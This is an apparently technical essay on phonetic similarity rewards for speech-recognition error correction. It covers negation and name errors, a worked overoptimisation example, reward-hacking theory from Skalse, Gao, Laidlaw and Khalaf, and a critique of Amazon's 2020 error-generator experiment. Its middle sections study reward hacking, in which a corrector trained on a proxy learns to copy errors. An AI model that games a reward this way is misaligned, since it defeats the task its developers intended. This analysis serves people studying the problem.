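A phonetic score counts a missing "not" as a difference of only three phonemes, even though it reverses the meaning of the sentence. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) uses the sentence "The project deadline is not flexible" to show a weakness in BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's vector representations of words. Without "not", the sentence still gets a BERTScore of 0.8741. Its phonetic similarity is 0.90, because 26 of the 29 phonemes match.

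The table lists this pair with others. "Depart at fifteen" comes from *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and the last two rows are query rewrites from Alexa.

| Original | Output | Edits | Similarity | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the project deadline is not flexible | the project deadline is flexible | 3 | 0.90 | Reversed |
| the project deadline is not flexible | the project deadline is fixed | 9 | 0.69 | Almost none |
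| depart at fifteen | depart at fifty | 1 | 0.93 | Wrong time |
| move the sofa | move the soda | 1 | 0.89 | Wrong object |
| move the sofa | move the couch | 4 | 0.56 | None |
| play carter five by lil wayne | play carter four by lil wayne | 2 | 0.89 | Wrong album |
| turn the volume to half | volume five | 10 | 0.38 | None |

"Sofa" and "couch" have no phonemes in common, so the similarity between the two words alone is 0. The 0.56 comes entirely from the shared words "move the". For a word-for-word transcript, a low score for "couch" is reasonable, because the speaker said "sofa". Ranking "soda" above "couch" is still wrong, because "soda" is also not what the speaker said and it changes the request. For query rewriting, the low score for "volume five" is a mistake, because Alexa can act on that request and it does what the customer wanted.

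Lu and colleagues show that the effect of a missing "not" depends on where it was in the sentence. In one of their examples, Maya is free for lunch but will not attend a meeting. In another, she is not free for lunch but will attend the meeting. Deleting "not" from either example produces the same sentence, in which she is free for lunch and will attend. The first error is more serious because people will expect her at the meeting. Both errors have a WER of 5.3% and a phonetic similarity of 0.95. BERTScore is slightly higher for the more serious error, at 0.953 against 0.951.

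Harmless changes can lower the score more than the missing "not" does. If a model keeps "not" in the first example but adds "um" and "uh" and repeats "the", the five extra phonemes lower the similarity to 0.93. A reward for closeness is therefore higher for the transcript that wrongly says Maya will attend.

### The same error in a longer sentence

As with "love" and "law", a missing "not" lowers the similarity less in a longer text. Deleting it from "not flexible" alone gives a similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.90 in the full sentence about the deadline and 0.95 in the 64-phoneme Maya example.

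This matters when the same cutoff applies to sentences of different lengths. A program that discards outputs scoring below 0.85 would catch the missing "not" in the two-word phrase but miss it in both longer texts.

Scores for whole systems tend to bunch near the top of the scale too, partly because even wrong words share sounds with the right ones. Phukon and colleagues tested three versions of one recogniser on speakers with dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or hard to control. The WER ranged from 40.3% to 23.3%, but the average phonetic similarity only ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. A system can therefore average 0.87 and still get many words wrong.

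### Names and other words with the wrong phonemes

All these calculations assume that the program has the right phonemes. G2P mistakes often do no harm, because a word usually gets the same wrong phonemes in both sentences, so the mistakes cancel out. They matter in the words that differ, which are often names. Harrington and colleagues found that 7.4% of substitutions involved proper nouns. The recogniser got "Bradford" wrong in 4 of 16 cases, with errors including "Baffin", "Brazil" and "profile".

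Suppose a customer asks for a song by Wale and the recogniser outputs "play love by wah lay". The correct repair is "play love by wale", which sounds the same when the name is pronounced correctly. But a program that pronounces "wale" like the English noun compares W AA L EY with W EY L and finds two edits. If the reward measures closeness to the recognised text, the correct repair scores 0.83, the same as "play love by molly".

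If the score uses the reference transcript instead, "Play love by whale" gets a perfect 1, because the program treats "wale" and "whale" as homophones. "Play love by wah lay", which matches how the rapper Wale's name is pronounced, gets 0.83. Adding his name to the dictionary by hand would fix this case, but not the same problem with other unfamiliar artists.

Names are a common weakness of G2P tools. *LatPhon* (2025), which presents a small G2P model for English and five Romance languages, lists proper nouns and foreign words among the model's main sources of error in English. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (2026) reports that the best language models got fewer than 0.6% of characters wrong when converting Japanese text to its phonetic script, but still describes proper nouns as a major source of errors in practice.

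Informal spellings are harder still for G2P systems. In *Phonemizing User-Generated Text*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) tested five systems on English social media posts. The systems had PERs between 10.5% and 18.8% on standard spellings and around 45% on informal ones such as "ppl" for "people" and "luv" for "love". Recognisers mostly output standard spellings, but song titles and artist names often don't use them.

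Some of the errors on standard words are probably only differences between valid transcriptions. Wirth (2025) compared several G2P tools in *OLaPh* and found that all did worse on English words missing from his system's dictionary. When he checked a sample by hand, many of the apparent errors were small differences in notation, and he also suspected a mixture of British and American pronunciations. A phonetic reward can count these differences as edits if its G2P tool uses one convention for some words and another for the rest.

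A word's alternative pronunciations can also affect the score. For example, Chen and colleagues generated the error "what is your favorite close" from "what is your favorite clothes". Many people pronounce "clothes" like the verb "close". *CMUdict* lists that pronunciation and one with an extra consonant. It also lists "close" with either a Z or an S at the end. The similarity between the two sentences ranges from 0.89 to 1, depending on which pronunciations the program uses.

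### Accents

The phonemes come from the written words, so they are the same for every speaker. In much of England, "sauce" and "source" sound the same, but the North American pronunciation in *CMUdict* has an R in "source", which makes them one edit apart. The reward therefore penalizes a corrector for changing one to the other, even when the speaker pronounces them the same.

Accents also change which mistakes a recogniser is likely to make. For one Hindi speaker whom O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen studied, the most common error was to write D where the speaker meant T. The speaker's T either lacked the puff of air that American English has at the start of a word or was made with the tongue curled back, and the recogniser had been trained on few examples of either sound. If this recogniser writes "den", there is a good chance the speaker said "ten". But plain edit distance puts "ten" and "men"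 equally far from "den", so it does not help a corrector choose the more likely word.

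## What happens when the score is maximised

Training can lead a model to a bad output even when the score ranks most of its outputs sensibly. For example, rewarding closeness to the recognised text can lead the model to copy that text exactly. The harm depends on what the model writes before training and how strongly training pushes it towards higher scores.

### Three possible outputs

Suppose a customer says "play love by wale", the recogniser writes "play law by wale", and a corrector can produce only three outputs. It can copy the recognised text, which is wrong and has a similarity to that text of 1.00. It can also write "play love by wale", which is right and has a similarity of 0.82, or "play music", which is wrong and has a similarity of 0.30. Before training, the probabilities of these outputs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively.

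Multiplying each starting probability by exp(b × similarity), then rescaling the results to add up to one, favours high scores. At b = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and a larger b gives the score more influence.

| b | Copy (wrong) | "play love by wale" (right) | "play music" (wrong) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
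| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The average similarity rises with each row of the table, but the chance of the right output rises at first and then falls far below its starting value.

At the start, similarity correlates moderately with correctness (0.48), mainly because "play music" is both wrong and low-scoring. Once "play music" has become rare, the remaining outputs differ mostly in whether they copy the error or fix it, and the copy scores higher. By b = 10, the correlation has fallen to −0.92.

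The same thing can happen without training. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Here it keeps the right output only if none of the n is a copy and at least one is right. The probability of this is 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, which is 0.39 for two samples, 0.30 for five and 0.11 for ten.

### Where the exponential weights come from

These weights are the exact solution of training with a KL penalty. Write p₀(y) for the starting probability of output y, p(y) for its probability after training, and s(y) for its similarity. Training maximises the average similarity minus the penalty:

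Σ p(y) s(y) − (1/b) Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence. The penalty's weight is 1/b, which is 0.33 for b = 3 and 0.05 for b = 20.

Now write q(y) for the exponentially weighted probabilities:

q(y) = p₀(y) exp(b s(y)) / Z

Z is the total that makes them add up to one. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = (1/b)(log[q(y) / p₀(y)] + log Z). Substituting this into the first formula leaves:

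(1/b) log Z − (1/b) Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. The best p is therefore q.

Wahi (2026) uses the same formula in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and warns that it does not model how a neural network learns or what training costs. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so its penalty weight does not translate directly into a value of b.

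Weakening the penalty and training for longer seem to have similar effects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes experiments that trained language models on scores from reward models, which predict what people will prefer. One large reward model stood in for human judges and gave the true score, and smaller ones served as proxies for it. Whatever the penalty, the true score depended only on how far the trained model had moved from its starting version, so the penalty acted like stopping early. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

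### The point where more optimisation hurts

Overoptimisation occurs when the average proxy reward rises between two stages of training while the average true reward falls. If the true reward is 1 for the right output and 0 for any other, its average is the probability of the right output.

As b increases, each probability changes at this rate:

rate of change of p(y) = p(y) × [s(y) − average similarity]

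Outputs that score above the current average gain probability and the others lose it, similar to how advantages work in GRPO. The right output scores 0.82, so its probability rises until the average reaches that score, peaking at 0.40 when b ≈ 2.8.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the term "reward hacking" only for a trained model that does worse on the true reward than its starting version. By that definition, hacking begins at about b = 6.8 in the example. Between b = 2.8 and b = 6.8, more optimisation lowers the true reward, but the model is still better than it was before training.

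Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in their language models. They found that the true score under reinforcement learning followed d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. They attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from, and the fall was smaller with larger reward models. Phoneme edit distance involves no learning beyond its G2P tool, so a bigger model or more data would not help much. The output that causes the problem here is also ordinary, and the corrector could produce it from the start.

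The early improvement in the example depends on a rather implausible corrector that writes "play music" half the time. If it instead copies its input with probability 0.80, writes the right request with probability 0.15 and writes "play music" with probability 0.05, the average similarity before training is 0.94. This is above the right request's similarity of 0.82, so the right request loses probability from the first step.

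Wahi gives an example with five outputs that shows both patterns. In the first case, the proxy reward is too high for two rare, poor outputs, and maximising it raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. In the second case, the proxy reward is too high for the most common output, which is worthless, and the average true reward falls from the start. A corrector that usually copies its input is closer to the second case.

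### Adding a reward for correctness

One remedy is to reward correctness as well. Let a correctness reward, which is 1 for the right output and 0 otherwise, carry a share w of the total:

total reward = (1 − w) × similarity + w × correctness

If w is the correctness reward's share of the total, the copy scores 1 − w and the right output scores 0.82(1 − w) + w. The right output scores higher only if w is more than 0.18/1.18, or about 15%. Below this share, the correctness reward only slows the decline in the chance of the right output as b increases. At b = 20, that chance is 0.30 and still falling towards zero with w at 10%, but 0.82 and rising with w at 20%.

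If the right output's similarity is g lower than the copy's, w has to exceed g/(1 + g). This threshold is about 11% for "imagine dragons" but a third for "Sherlock Holmes". Anyone who uses one weight for all requests has to set it high enough for the repairs with the largest g.

A program needs a reference transcript or a human judge to identify the right output. With a reference, it could compare the output's phonemes with those of the reference instead of those of the recognised text. The right output then scores 1, the copy 0.82 and "play music" 0.27. The chance of the right output rises steadily with b and reaches 0.90 at b = 10.

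### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Even this better reward fails a strict safety test. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward "hackable" if some policy has a higher average proxy reward than another policy but a lower average true reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as the probability that a language model chooses a particular next word after the text so far.

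For example, one corrector might write the right request half the time and "play music" the other half. Its average similarity to the reference is 0.64. A second corrector always copies the recogniser's error, so it is never right, but its average similarity is 0.82. The phonetic reward ranks the three individual outputs acceptably, but it ranks the second corrector above the first.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable. Their theorem applies when there are finitely many situations and actions, rewards depend only on the current situation and action, and the set of policies contains an "open set". This is roughly a region where any small change to a policy's probabilities gives another policy in the set. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.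 Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

In the example with three outputs, the two rewards can agree on every mixture of outputs only if the proxy is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. Correctness is 0 for both wrong outputs, so the proxy would have to score them equally. Giving wrong outputs different amounts of partial credit makes a phonetic reward informative, but it also makes the reward hackable.

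Skalse and colleagues also show that for any finite set of policies, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition that rules out sets that are too simple. For example, with only two policies, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either the same way as the true reward or the opposite way. If three correctors each always write one of the three outputs, ranking them by similarity to the reference never reverses their order by correctness.

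Some proxies are still unsafe on small sets. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that earns the same proxy reward for each room it cleans. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy never reverses the true order. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone. A phoneme count has the same weakness because it gives the three phonemes of "not" the same weight as any other three.

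The theorem doesn't strictly cover a real language model, which has far fewer parameters than there are possible sentences and so can't make every small change to their probabilities independently. More importantly, hackability only means that a bad change exists, and Skalse and colleagues write that it is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example, training on similarity to the reference steadily improves the corrector, even though that reward is hackable.

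### The hacking threshold

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study when the true reward starts to fall. They consider methods in which one setting, such as the number of samples in best-of-n, controls how strongly the proxy influences the output. The hacking threshold is the value of this setting beyond which the average true reward falls, although the average proxy reward and the distance from the starting model keep rising.

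The theorem is that, as the setting increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This holds if the true reward is bounded and a higher setting shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in a regular way, as best-of-n and the exponential weights above do. The true reward can otherwise vary with the proxy in any way.

The theorem is too broad as worded. For example, suppose four outputs have similarities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, only the second and fourth are right, and their starting probabilities are in the proportions 1, 0.1, 0.0001 and 0.000000001. The chance of a right output is 9% at b = 0, 83% at b = 14, 17% at b = 28 and 92% at b = 42, so it changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with b.

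The conclusion holds if the true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy score increases. The three-output example meets this condition because the right output lies between the two wrong ones in similarity. The threshold in that example is b ≈ 2.8.

A real corrector handles many requests, and optimisation affects accuracy differently for each. If the recognised text is already correct, copying is right and more optimisation only helps. For "Sherhams", the correct repair starts to lose probability once the average similarity passes about 0.5. The same penalty weight applies to every request, so overall accuracy could peak at a point that is wrong for most of them, or rise and fall more than once. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm for finding the threshold, but it needs true scores for a sample of outputs, which for a corrector means reference transcripts or human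 judgements.

### Which scoring errors do harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies the mistakes in a proxy by their effect on training. The analysis covers a single input, exact gradients and a simplified model in which each output has a fixed list of features. An important cut-off is the average proxy reward before training. It is 0.596 in the original example, where the program compares each output with the recognised text.

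An output that scores below this average generally does not gain probability, so its exact score matters little. "Play music" should score 0 but scores 0.30, which is harmless. The copy should also score 0 but scores 1.00, the highest score, which is the classic harmful error. Wrong scores for outputs that are very unlikely at the start have little effect, at least when training is limited.

Training with a reward based on the reference transcript can get stuck on copying the input. The copy scores 0.82, which is below the right output but well above the average of 0.60, so training can concentrate on it first if it starts out much more likely than the right output. Shang and colleagues simulated a similar case with rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. The model settled on the mediocre output for a long time. When they lowered the mediocre output's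 reward to −1, the model went straight to the best one.

They found something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. For some other pairs, the partial reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Training a corrector involves the same choice. An exact-match reward gives no credit for a copied error, but under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of outputs that are all wrong.

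Training may be less likely to get stuck in error correction than in the simulation, which treated the outputs as unrelated. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre output does not necessarily block progress if its features resemble those of the best one. "Play law by wale" and "play love by wale" share three of their four words, so making one more likely could make the other more likely too.

Some scoring errors help when correcting transcripts. If the speaker said "move the sofa", the output "move the couch" keeps the meaning but is a mediocre transcript. Its low phonetic score could train the model to use the exact words instead of paraphrasing, though this would not benefit query rewriting.

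### The case for limited optimisation

An imperfect proxy can still be worth using if training stops early enough. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a minimum for the improvement in true reward:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σₚ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards on the starting model's outputs, and must be positive. σ and σₚ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards on the same outputs, and χ² is another measure of how far the model has moved. In the original three-output example, r is 0.48. At b = 3, the formula guarantees that the chance of the right output rises by at least 0.07, and the actual rise is 0.10. At b = 10, it guarantees no rise, and the chance falls by 0.10.

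Laidlaw and colleagues also tested this in five settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and a language model. Training on the proxy made the system worse in all five without a penalty, but improved it in all five with a χ² penalty of the right kind and strength. For the language model, the true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty but rose to 16.8 with the usual KL penalty and 16.9 with a χ² penalty. These figures are for the penalty strengths that gave the best true score, so they show what is possible when someone can measure the real goal.

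A team training a corrector could regularly check a sample of its outputs for meaning and stop training when they get worse. But stopping early helps only if training improves the corrector at first. When the reward is closeness to the recognised text and the corrector already copies most of it, the right repair usually scores below average from the start, so it is best not to train on this reward at all.

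## The Amazon experiment that trained with a phonetic reward

The Amazon experiment, published by Chen and colleagues in December 2020, still seems to be the clearest case of training a text model on phoneme edit distance. Their model generated recognition errors instead of correcting them. A good output no longer had the customer's intended meaning, so the results can't show whether a corrector trained on the same score would preserve meaning. They do give some evidence on whether the score leads to more useful training data.

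### Turning good requests into bad ones

A query rewriting system learns from pairs of failed requests and their replacements. Such pairs are scarce, but successful requests are plentiful, so Chen and colleagues had their model corrupt them and paired each corrupted version with the original.

Translation researchers use the same method, called back-translation. To get more data for training an English-to-German system, for instance, they machine-translate real German sentences into English. The German text the system learns to produce is therefore always real.

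The researchers trained Amazon's error generator on 3,471,063 pairs of transcripts from the recogniser's ranked lists. In each pair, they treated the top transcript as the good request and a wrong transcript of the same recording as the corrupted one. This relies on the recogniser's ranking, which can be wrong. In the "blew my mind" example, the correct spelling came third.

The two transcripts in each pair come from the same recording, so in most pairs they probably sound alike. A model trained on these pairs should therefore learn to write similar-sounding errors even without a phonetic reward.

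### The three rewards

As printed, the phonetic reward equals the normalised phoneme distance. If the correct transcript is "play love by wale", the output "play law by wale" therefore gets a reward of 2/11, and an exact copy gets 0.

A second reward measures the difference in meaning. A language model turns each request into a vector, and the program compares the two:

semantic reward = 1 − cosine similarity of the vectors

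Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, so a paraphrase should earn close to 0. The third reward mixes the other two, with α set to 0.5:

combined reward = α × phonetic reward + (1 − α) × semantic reward

The training method, self-critical policy gradient, uses the reward of the model's normal output as its baseline. Early in training, the normal output for the Wale request might be an exact copy, with a phonetic reward of 0. A sampled "play law by wale" then scores 0.18 above the baseline and becomes more likely. Once "play law by wale" is the normal output, a copy scores 0.18 below the baseline and "play jazz by wale" scores 0.09 above it. The baseline rises as training goes on, so training keeps favoring errors that sound less like the original request. The one-word request "stop" earns the maximum reward of 1, because turning it into the Wale request takes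 eleven edits.

Ordinary training on the example pairs should keep the model from going that far. Chen and colleagues write that they combined the reward with this training, but the objective they give for this stage contains only the reward, and they don't say how they balanced the two. Training ran for at most 20,000 steps and could stop early, which would also have limited how much the model changed.

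### Results on two kinds of failed request

The researchers compared four error generators. Three used one of the rewards, and the fourth was BART, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on the example pairs without a reward.

Each generator corrupted good requests already in the rewriting system's training data, so the synthetic pairs added new errors but no new correct requests. They increased the training set from 3.45 million pairs to about 7.3 million.

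The rewriting system in this test was a retrieval model. For each failed request, it returned the closest matches from an index of requests that had satisfied customers over one month. There were two test sets, each with around 10,000 examples. One contained requests with recognition errors, and the other contained requests that customers had rephrased themselves, with human judges checking the pairs.

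The table gives the relative gain in precision over a system trained without synthetic data. Top-1 precision is the share of requests for which the first result was right, and top-5 precision is measured over the first five results.

| Reward for the error generator | Recognition errors, top 1 | Recognition errors, top 5 | Rephrasings, top 1 | Rephrasings, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 2.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
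| Phonetic | 6.5% | 2.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Semantic | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Combined | 3.7% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

The phonetic reward produced the largest gain on recognition errors, 6.5%, but the generator without a reward achieved over half of that. Chen and colleagues withheld the baseline for business reasons, saying only that it was in the low 50s. If it was 52%, the phonetic reward raised top-1 precision to about 55.4%, compared with 53.9% for the generator without a reward, a difference of about 150 correct results in 10,000 requests. Each precision figure has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of test requests alone. Training the same model again would add further variation, but the paper reports only one result per model. It describes all the numbers as statistically significant, which is hard to make sense of for a gain of 0%, and doesn't name a test.

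The paper describes the model without a reward as a fine-tuned BART and the others as "sequence-to-sequence" models, but doesn't specify whether those started from BART too. If they didn't, the starting model could also explain part of the difference in results.

On customers' own rephrasings, the phonetic reward gave no gain at top 1. This is plausible, since customers who rephrase a request usually change more than a few sounds. But there is no result here for the generator without the reward, so it is unclear whether the phonetic reward removed a benefit or there was none to begin with.

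The semantic reward's 3.3% gain on rephrasings is hard to explain, because all the generators learned from alternative transcripts of the same recording, which contain few real paraphrases. The semantic model's sample outputs have missing words and a wrong number, and none is a rephrasing. Perhaps larger changes of any kind made the retrieval model less dependent on exact wording.

### Did the reward favour closeness or distance?

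Chen and colleagues describe recognition errors as "similar in phonemes but different in semantic meanings". That description suggests a reward for closeness in sound and distance in meaning, but the formulas reward distance in both.

The researchers probably did reward phonetic distance, since most of the text agrees with the formulas. In the introduction, they give phonetic dissimilarity as an example of a reward for recognition errors, and in the discussion they credit the good result to "maximizing phonetic distance". They reason that a small change in sound may not change the customer's intention enough.

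The sample outputs fit this interpretation less well. The table lists all nine, with phonetic distances calculated from standard dictionary pronunciations and divided by the length of the longer sequence.

| Reward | Good request | Generated request | Phonetic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | what is your favorite clothes | what is your favorite close | 0 to 0.11 |
| Phonetic | play love by wale | play law by wale | 0.18 |
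| Phonetic | what does a dog sound like | what does a dug sound like | 0.06 |
| Semantic | when does summer end in this year | when does summer this year | 0.24 |
| Semantic | one hundred seventeen times two | one hundred and seventy times two | 0.15 |
| Semantic | air conditioning in the summer | conditioning in the summer | 0.10 |
| Combined | is today the last day of ramadan | is today the last of ramadan | 0.09 |
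| Combined | turn your own volume down | turn on your own volume down | 0.11 |
| Combined | i do not appreciate you | i don't not appreciate you | 0.17 |

The average distance is about 0.1 for the phonetic model and 0.16 for the semantic one. Three chosen examples per model are weak evidence, but "dug" for "dog" is a surprising output from a model trained hard to produce text that sounds different. Either the reward had only a small effect, or the code used the opposite sign from the paper.

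The gain on recognition errors could have come from rewarding either phonetic distance or phonetic closeness. A reward for distance may have discouraged copies and trivial changes while ordinary training kept the errors realistic. If the reward was for closeness, ordinary training may have supplied the errors and the reward discouraged those that sounded wrong. The average phonetic distance of each model's outputs would probably show which reward was used, especially alongside the share of exact copies, but the paper reports neither figure.

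The sign matters even more for the combined reward, because the researchers introduced that reward to capture errors that sound similar but mean something different. The next table uses invented semantic rewards to compare the printed formula with a version that rewards closeness in sound.

| Output for "play love by wale" | Phonetic distance | Semantic reward | Combined, as printed | Combined, closeness in sound |
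|---|---|---|---|---|
| play love by wale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| play law by wale | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| play jazz by wale | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| stop | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Rewarding closeness in sound gives the realistic error the highest score, but the printed formula scores "stop" much higher. On recognition errors, the combined reward did no better than no reward at top 1 and did worse at top 5. If the researchers used the formula as printed, they never tested rewarding errors that sound similar but differ in meaning, so this result isn't evidence against doing so.

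### What the experiment left untested

Chen and colleagues tried only one mixing weight, 0.5. Policy-gradient training responds to differences in reward between outputs, so equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If semantic rewards typically varied twice as much as phonetic ones, they would have had about twice the influence. Other weights might have given a better combined result with either sign.

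Nobody checked by hand whether the generated requests were plausible recognition errors, or whether they were errors at all. "One hundred and seventy times two" is clearly a different calculation from the original, but "is today the last of ramadan" could be read as a slightly clumsy version of the same question. A manual check would also have shown how often the phonetic model produced nonsense, which a distance reward encourages.

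All the experiments were in English. The researchers expected larger gains in languages and subject areas with less data, but did not test this. They tested a single retrieval model, not the complete Alexa system. They also compared their generators only with each other and with using no synthetic data, although several other ways of simulating recognition errors already existed.

### Other ways of simulating recognition errors

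Another method uses phoneme distance as a limit instead of a reward. In *An Approach to Improve Robustness of NLP Systems against ASR Errors*, Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 930,000 pairs of correct and misrecognised sentences. The model then generated five corrupted versions of each new sentence. They discarded any version whose phoneme edit distance from the original, divided by the original's length, exceeded a threshold, and picked one of the rest at random.

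The researchers used these sentences to train English-to-German translation systems and tested them on recognised speech. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On one test set, training without synthetic errors gave a BLEU score of 13.9. Adding them raised the score to 19.7 with a threshold of 0.5, 20.2 with a threshold of 1, and 18.6 with no threshold. On a second test set, the threshold made almost no difference.

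A threshold of 1 is very loose. Even "stop" would barely pass as a corruption of the Wale request, so the filter mainly removes overly long outputs. The slightly lower score at 0.5 suggests that some fairly distant errors are useful. This gives some support to the argument that a model learns too little from tiny changes, but it doesn't support pushing for ever greater distance.

Cui and colleagues also tried replacing a tenth of the words with similar-sounding dictionary words. This gave a BLEU score of 13.7 on the first test set, slightly lower than with no synthetic errors. Real recognition errors depend on context and often cross word boundaries, so swapping single words imitates them poorly. The trained generator could also change more of each sentence, which may explain some of its advantage.

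Lee, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Keyword-Aware ASR Error Augmentation for Robust Dialogue State Tracking*, compared several simulators on the task of extracting details, such as a hotel's name, from a conversation with recognition errors. Their own method gives a large language model examples of real errors that sound similar to the sentence, as measured by normalised phoneme edit distance, and prompts it to add errors to the important words.

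| Source of added training text | Similarity in sound | Names changed | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.8% |
| Synthetic speech, recognised again | 98.9% | 38.8% | 46.3% |
| Translation-style error generator | 94.1% | 39.6% | 47.7% |
| Random word edits | 61.1% | 70.0% | 47.7% |
| Back-translation | 77.2% | 73.5% | 49.2% |
| Prompted model, general errors only | 93.1% | 68.8% | 50.7% |
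| Prompted model, errors in important words too | 91.6% | 95.5% | 51.1% |

The errors closest in sound helped least, apparently because they left most names intact. The translation-style generator, the nearest equivalent to Amazon's model without a reward, had the same problem. But similarity in sound still seems to help. Random edits changed about as many names as the prompted model's general errors, but gave accuracy three points lower. Back-translation, which here means paraphrasing a sentence by translating it into another language and back, also did fairly well, so some of the benefit may come from varied wording rather than anything specific to speech.

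Counting a recogniser's actual mistakes avoids the need to choose a distance. In *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (2020), Wang, Fazel-zarandi and colleagues, who also worked at Amazon, aligned recognised text with reference transcripts and counted how often each word or short phrase was misrecognised as another. Their simulator then replaced phrases at those rates. The test task was to label what a customer was doing, such as asking for information, in a conversation about restaurants.

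Adding simulated errors raised a small network's accuracy on recognised text from 76.9% to 80.8%, but raised the accuracy of BERT, a much larger pretrained model, only from 80.8% to 81.1%. Many of the remaining mistakes could not be corrected, because the recogniser had turned "Danish" into "the address" or "no Thai" into "no hi". Realistic errors clearly helped the small network more than random ones. Random replacements at the recogniser's overall error rate gave 77.0%, while replacements based on counts of its mistakes gave 79.7%. Realism made little difference with BERT.

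A simulator can also create speech and run a recogniser on it. In *Telephonetic*, Larson, Lahlou and colleagues (2019) did this with seven synthetic voices and trained a language model on the resulting errors. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, fell from 92.9 to 49.1 on text with such errors and rose from 37.5 to 42.1 on clean text. Since the test errors came from the same process as the training errors, these results don't show how the model would handle real speech.

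In *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025) used the method to train correctors on about 40 million sentences. Their recogniser had also been trained on synthetic speech and got only about 2% of words wrong on it, so they altered the audio and the recogniser to produce more errors. Data with more errors generally led to better correctors, but several data sets with a WER near 13.7% produced systems with final WERs ranging from 3.81% to 3.97%. The researchers found no measure that reliably predicted which data would work best.

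The results also show that evidence from the recording helped. On the harder of two audiobook tests, the recogniser alone had a WER of 4.44%. Accepting the corrector's output on its own raised this to 4.57%, while combining the corrector with the recogniser's scores for several transcripts lowered it to 3.53%.

### Later uses of phoneme distance

No later published system appears to train a text-only corrector on the phonetic reward. Peyghan and colleagues survey many correctors that use pronunciation in some other way, including FASPell and DANCER. FASPell has a language model propose replacements and scores them by similarity in sound, appearance and meaning. DANCER looks up names that sound like a suspected error and rejects those that don't match any of the recogniser's alternatives.

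Some correctors, such as *RoBART* from *Error Correction in ASR using Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022), take phonemes as input alongside the recognised text. RoBART learns from the mistakes of a deliberately weaker recogniser. *Phonetically-Augmented Discriminative Rescoring for Voice Search Error Correction* describes a voice search system that uses phoneme edits to find alternative queries and a separate ranking model to choose among them. These designs use similarity in sound to inform a decision, but they don't train the model to maximise it.

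For practical reasons, it is better not to use the phonetic reward in correction. When a reference transcript is available, a program can count word errors instead, as Shivakumar and colleagues do. Without one, the phonetic reward favours copying the recogniser's output.

The most similar work in text correction is *CEC-Zero*, in which Lin, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to correct Chinese spelling, with a reward based on meaning instead of sound. Like the Amazon team, they started from clean sentences and generated the errors, but they used fixed rules, such as swapping characters that sound the same. They then trained the corrector itself, rewarding it for similarity in meaning to the clean sentence and for agreement with the model's other attempts at the same correction. The larger of their two models averaged 68.2% on F1, a score that accounts for both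 missed errors and wrong corrections. This was about ten points above the best open model without this training.

A phonetic reward could not have taught the model to undo the homophone swaps, but a reward based on meaning lets the model reword the input. In an example Lin and colleagues use to illustrate their method, the input is a request to contact a finance company "as soon as possible", and the correction replaces that phrase with "immediately". This may be fine in a customer service message, but it is a mistake in a transcript.

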